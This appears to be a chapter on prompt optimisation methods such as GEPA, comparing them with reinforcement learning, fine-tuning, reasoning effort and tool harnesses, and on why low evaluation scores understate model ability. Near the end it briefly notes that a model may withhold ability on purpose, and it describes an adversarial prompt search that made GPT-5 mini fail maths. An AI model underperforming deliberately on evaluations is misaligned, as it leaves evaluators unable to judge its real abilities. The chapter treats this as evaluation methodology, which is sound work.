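A score of 62% tells the writer that a prompt is mediocre, but not what is wrong with it. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, give the writer more to read. Their method works like this:

1. Start a pool containing one simple prompt.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a few training tasks. Keep the model's reasoning, its answers and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages.
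3. Have a language model read all this, work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and score it on a separate validation set.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

In step 2, GEPA records which prompts did best on each validation task and favours those that lead on the most tasks. If one contract prompt is best at finding renewal deadlines and another is best at finding conflicts over rates, both stay in the pool, and later rewrites can build on either. Across four tasks, this rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompt, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt so far.

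### Prompt search against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, scores the answers, and adjusts the weights to make the better-than-average ones more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model. These are the scores on new questions, in per cent:

| Task | Starting prompt | GEPA | GRPO |
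|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several documents) | 42.3 | 62.3 | 43.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 52.3 | 38.7 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 91.9 | 86.7 |
| IFBench (following checkable instructions) | 36.9 | 38.6 | 35.9 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 32.0 | 38.0 |

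GEPA gained 9.6 points on average and GRPO 3.7. GEPA also needed far fewer trials, where a trial is one scored run on one task: an average of 3,936 per benchmark, compared with 24,000. (The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer comes from IFBench. It counts only the trials GEPA needed to find its best prompt, which gained less than 2 points there.)

This is about the strongest case for prompting. When Chen later ran GEPA on GPT-4.1 mini, a search and its final test cost about $11 per benchmark. The method also works on commercial models whose weights users can't change, and it produces a prompt that people can read and edit.

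Nearly two thirds of GEPA's total gain came from HotpotQA and HoVer, and its HotpotQA prompts suggest why. On HotpotQA, the model searches for documents, summarises what it finds, and then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for the second query contained only an instruction to produce a field called "query" from two other fields. GEPA added an explanation that the query should find documents the first search had missed. A new colleague would have needed to know that too, so much of this gain probably came from completing the specification. Any developer who noticed the omission could have done the same.

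GEPA also received written feedback, while GRPO received only scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends considering separately which behaviours a method can produce, how efficiently it finds them, and how much its feedback reveals. GEPA's small number of trials is good evidence that it searches efficiently, but it doesn't show that prompts can produce everything training can. On AIME, where there is less to explain about the task, GRPO gained 10.7 points and GEPA gained 4.7.

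### Gains that lasted and gains that didn't

Chen reran GEPA on the same six benchmarks. The average score rose from 50.2% to 61.1% on GPT-4.1 mini and from 51.1% to 62.5% on Qwen3 8B, so the original gains replicated well. But a simple method similar to APE, which doesn't use any information about what went wrong, reached 61.1% and 62.1% with 55% fewer trials.

This tie makes the simple method look slightly better than it is, because Chen gave it a longer run on HoVer after a short one did badly. GEPA also kept a 6-point lead on HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 mini. Still, on many tasks, most of the improvement seems to come from proposing many prompts and testing them.

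A prompt's score during the search can greatly overstate how well it does on new questions. The simple method's best IFBench prompt for GPT-4.1 mini scored 96.7% on the validation questions but 51.5% on new ones, only 3.4 points above the starting prompt. Chen's figures imply that the search tried about 20 prompts on 30 questions each. Picking the luckiest of those would add roughly 17 points, well short of the 45-point gap, so the validation questions must also have been easier.

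Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tried GEPA on two newer models. On 250 new MATH-500 questions, it raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% on Qwen3.8-27B. Part of DeepSeek's gain came from better-formatted answers. GEPA's prompt specified how to write them, for example as exact values instead of decimals, and the share of replies with a readable final answer rose by 3.6 points.

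On HotpotQA, GEPA did not improve either model's score, and on Qwen it returned the starting prompt. Giummarra and colleagues had put all the paragraphs in the context, so there was no second search query for a prompt to explain, which probably explains much of the difference from the original experiment. SkillOpt, a rival method that edits a file of advice, raised Qwen's HotpotQA score by 15.6 points on validation questions but lowered it by 3.2 points on new ones.

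Other tests from 2026 range from solid gains to collapse:

- In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), GEPA raised an agent's score from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 new tasks, none of which shared a topic with those used in the search.
- In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on new ones.
- In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 GEPA runs spent 250 calls and returned the starting prompt unchanged.
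- In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA had only 30 training examples, and its prompts scored 34.0% where the starting prompt scored 62.4%.

A search can go wrong by filling the prompt with details of its practice tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a coding agent grew from 5 lines to 195. It included lessons for named benchmark tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. Those details can't help with a different task, but the model still has to read them every time.

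*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging result. It tested six search methods, including APE and OPRO but not GEPA, on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 49% of the 72 runs produced a prompt that did worse than the plain one.

On one task, however, all six methods helped, and the best raised the score from 68.0 to 74.8. That task called for a structured evaluation in JSON, a data format. Haiku could write one but didn't by default, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call "can but doesn't". On the other three tasks, ordinary prose was good enough, and the best method for each gained at most 1.1 points. The searches had only 20 training questions, so these results show what a small team might get rather than the most that search can do.

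Zhang and colleagues suggest spending ten minutes testing 10 to 20 prompts on 20 questions, and paying for a search only if the best one beats the plain prompt by more than 2 points. The idea is sensible, but with so few questions, the best scorer of 20 equally good prompts could easily lead by that much by chance.

The MATH-500 answers in the wrong form and the HotpotQA queries that missed their purpose are also examples of "can but doesn't". In each case, the prompt left out something that could be said in a sentence or two, and the model could act on it once told.

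### What thousands of labelled examples add

Some standards can't be stated in a few sentences. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, compared prompted models with a fine-tuned one on detecting moral values (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in social media posts. For example, "My heart breaks seeing children separated from families at the border" expresses care.

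They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small model that classifies text instead of writing it. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really express the value) with recall (the share of posts expressing the value that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are the F1 scores averaged over the five values, where 1 is perfect:

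| Model | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on posts from the same site | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| DeBERTa, trained on posts from the other site | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini, prompted | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Better prompts raised F1 by at most 0.078 for any value, which wouldn't close the gap on Twitter. Most of the prompted models' errors were missed cases. On Reddit, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 70% of the posts that expressed sanctity.

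However, when DeBERTa's training posts come from the other site, its lead falls from 0.12 to 0.02 on Reddit and from 0.20 to 0.06 on Twitter. So most of what DeBERTa gained from training was specific to one site's topics and labellers. The labelling rule was also unusual, because a post counted as expressing a value if even one labeller thought so. A model that judges posts as most readers would is bound to miss some of these.

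The comparison also slightly favours DeBERTa, which outputs a probability. Its published recall and miss rate don't add up to 100%, so Skórski and Landowska must have used different cut-offs for different measures. The prompted models, which date from 2025 or earlier, gave only yes-or-no answers.

Fine-tuning therefore looks best when the standard is fixed and idiosyncratic and there are many examples. DeBERTa was fine-tuned on about 28,000 labelled tweets. The office manager may have a few dozen annotated contracts, which is plenty for a prompt but not much for training.

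### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Training can change a model in ways that a prompt can't, but reinforcement learning may do little of this. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues argue that the base model already sometimes produces the lines of reasoning that the model uses after such training. They also found that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows as training goes on.

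They measure the chance of getting at least one correct answer in many attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model answers each of two questions correctly 5% of the time. After training, it gets one right 95% of the time and never solves the other. The training makes the model far more useful with one attempt per question, raising its average from 5% to 47.5%, but it also reduces the range of questions the model can solve. With a hundred attempts per question, the base model solves both almost every time, while the trained model solves only one.

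On this view, reinforcement learning works much like a good prompt, because both make the model more likely to give an answer it could already give. That would help explain why GEPA could compete with GRPO. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can add new patterns of reasoning.

The argument has weak points. A model given many attempts can succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues' separate analysis of the reasoning itself therefore matters more than the counts. A language model also gives some probability to almost any text, so whether an answer was "already there" depends on the minimum probability required. For most users, a method that works once in ten thousand attempts has no practical use.

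*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that training can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks. The sequence might matter because a model has almost nothing to learn from if it never succeeds. If it solves a problem once in ten thousand attempts and training allows eight, the chance of even one success is less than 0.1%. Practice on easier problems could raise the odds enough for learning to start. Yue and colleagues tested six training methods that were popular in 2025, so their results don't show what a different method could do.

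Prompting and training can also work together. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes a method that reruns GEPA at intervals during reinforcement learning. On a hard version of HoVer, it reached 22.9%, compared with 18.7% when all the prompt search came before training. Much more search beforehand made no difference. The weights and the prompt had also adapted to each other. The trained weights scored 21.2% with their own prompt but 17.9% with one tuned for the base model, so even a single round of training can make an excellent prompt out of date.

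### More computation

Users can also raise a reasoning model's effort setting, which lets it use more tokens before it answers. Anthropic recommends "high" for most work with Claude Fable 5, "xhigh" for the hardest tasks, and "medium" or "low" for routine ones. It also reports that Fable 5's lower settings often beat earlier models at "xhigh", so choosing a newer model may matter more than the effort setting.

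Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, collected results for models at different settings. The last column below follows from their figures:

| Model | Benchmark | Change of setting | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens used, relative to the lower setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond | High to extra high | +0.3 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | High to extra high | +1.3 | 1.7 times |
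| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro | Medium to extra high | +1.5 | 5.9 times |
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 | Medium to extra high | +2.3 | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench | Medium to extra high | −0.5 | 3.3 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | High to maximum | −1.7 | 2.7 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | High to maximum | +2.4 | 1.6 times |

Extra effort clearly brings diminishing returns here. Wani and colleagues suggest that overthinking may explain the two declines, but both are small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek's decline on GPQA Diamond is about three of the 198 questions, and the decline on LiveCodeBench is smaller still, at half a point.

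They also compared models with and without reasoning. Reasoning was most worthwhile on competition mathematics, programming and following instructions, and least on tests of knowledge such as MMLU-Pro. This makes sense, because each step of a proof limits the next, whereas thinking for longer won't recover a fact the model never learned. The researchers work for Lenovo, which sells hardware for running models in-house. That is a reason to be cautious about their cost comparisons, but less so about their accuracy figures, most of which come from the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

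*FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger drop. Its benchmark consists of problems with no known best solution, such as packing irregular blocks into the smallest possible rectangle. The model writes a program, and software scores it against a human expert's. On the algorithm problems, GPT-5 Thinking did better at medium effort than at low, but its score fell from 15.3 points at medium to 12.6 at high. Each request had a 20-minute limit, which may have caused part of the drop if some high-effort attempts ran past it.

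Computation can also be used for more attempts. When Mang and colleagues let each model try five times and kept the best program, Gemini 3.0 Pro's score on the algorithm problems rose from 29.4 to 52.1 and GPT-5 Thinking's from 10.9 to 24.4. Very few prompt changes can raise a score this much. But the method works only because software can score the five programs to find the best one, and nobody has written such a scorer for contract summaries.

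### Changing the software around the model

Tools can supply what neither a prompt nor longer thinking can. Agrawal and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on writing kernels, small programs that do heavy calculations on a specialised chip. The measure was how much of the chip's capacity for such calculations the programs used. The model stayed the same, and in every set-up it could revise its program up to ten times after seeing error messages and speed measurements:

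| Addition to the basic set-up | Average share of capacity used (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.3 |
| Passages from technical manuals | 16.3 |
| Manuals, plus prompts from an older search method | 19.0 |
| One prompt written by GEPA, without the manuals | 26.9 |

The manuals alone nearly quadrupled the result. GEPA's prompt then did better without them, but during the search GEPA had looked up passages of the manuals related to each error and put the lessons into the prompt. The prompt therefore still depended on the manuals for knowledge of the chip, and on the compiler for finding out which parts of that knowledge mattered. It was also tuned on the same kernels used to score it, so it might help less with a new kernel.

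A harness can also divide the work among several model calls. Tests of these designs are easy to get wrong, because a researcher who spends a week on the prompts for a favourite design and an hour on those for its rival will probably find that the favourite does better. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) addresses this by using GEPA to tune every design's prompts under the same budget.

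Choosing each prompt in a chain separately may work nearly as well as testing every combination, which would make chains easier to tune. Zhang and colleagues built systems in which one agent passes its answer to another, wrote ten prompts for each agent and tried all 100 combinations on 30 questions. The best combination beat the separately chosen prompts by at most 3.3 points. Each agent's prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in scores, while the question explained between 19% and 91%. The experiment used two modest models and simple two-step chains, so longer or more complex systems may behave differently.

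Anthropic's advice for long jobs with Fable 5 concerns the harness as much as the prompt. It recommends giving the model somewhere to keep notes from earlier runs, and having separate agents with a fresh context check the work. Anthropic finds that these agents tend to do better than a model criticising its own work. Anthropic gives no figures, but the advice fits the evidence that models rely too heavily on their own earlier answers.

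### Why a low score proves little

When people test models for abilities, especially dangerous ones, a failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because it may only have had a poor prompt, too little computation or the wrong tools. A success does show that the model can do the task, unless it had memorised the answer or guessed it. A model's score is therefore a lower bound on its ability.

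Giummarra and colleagues express this as headroom, the gap between a model's score with a basic prompt and the best score any text could get from it:

H = s_max − s_base

Nobody can measure s_max directly. A better prompt shows that H is at least as large as the improvement, but H may be above zero even if nobody finds one. The same applies to effort and tools, which the definition holds fixed, so elicitation has to cover them too.

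Adding one sentence to the prompt greatly improved GPT-5 Thinking's results on the block-packing problem in *FrontierCS*. With the original prompt, its programs broke the rules in about 30% of attempts, and the rest scored between 20 and 70. The model tended to store the blocks as a list of moves, which matched the required output but made overlaps hard to detect. Mang and colleagues added an instruction to keep track of the rectangle in a grid and convert to the required format at the end. Failures fell to about 10%, and nearly 80% of attempts scored between 80 and 85. An evaluator with only the original prompt would have badly underestimated the model. But writing the extra sentence took someone who knew how to solve the problem, and evaluators won't always have such a person.

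A prompt can also hide an ability that a model normally shows. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for harmless-looking additions that would make GPT-5 mini fail. Putting trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins around the normal instructions cut the model's score on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. In most replies, the model had copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in, so the score alone could have made it look bad at mathematics.

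Anthropic warns that testing Fable 5 only on simple work tends to understate its abilities. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but two models can look identical on tasks that are easy for both.

A model may also withhold ability on purpose, in which case trying harder to write a clear request may not reveal it.

Evaluators can't try every combination of prompt, effort setting, tools and number of attempts, but they can report the ones they tried. If they searched for the best combination, they also need to score it on new tasks. Otherwise they may replace an underestimate with an overestimate. Chen's score of 96.7% on the IFBench validation questions, for example, would have been an overestimate.
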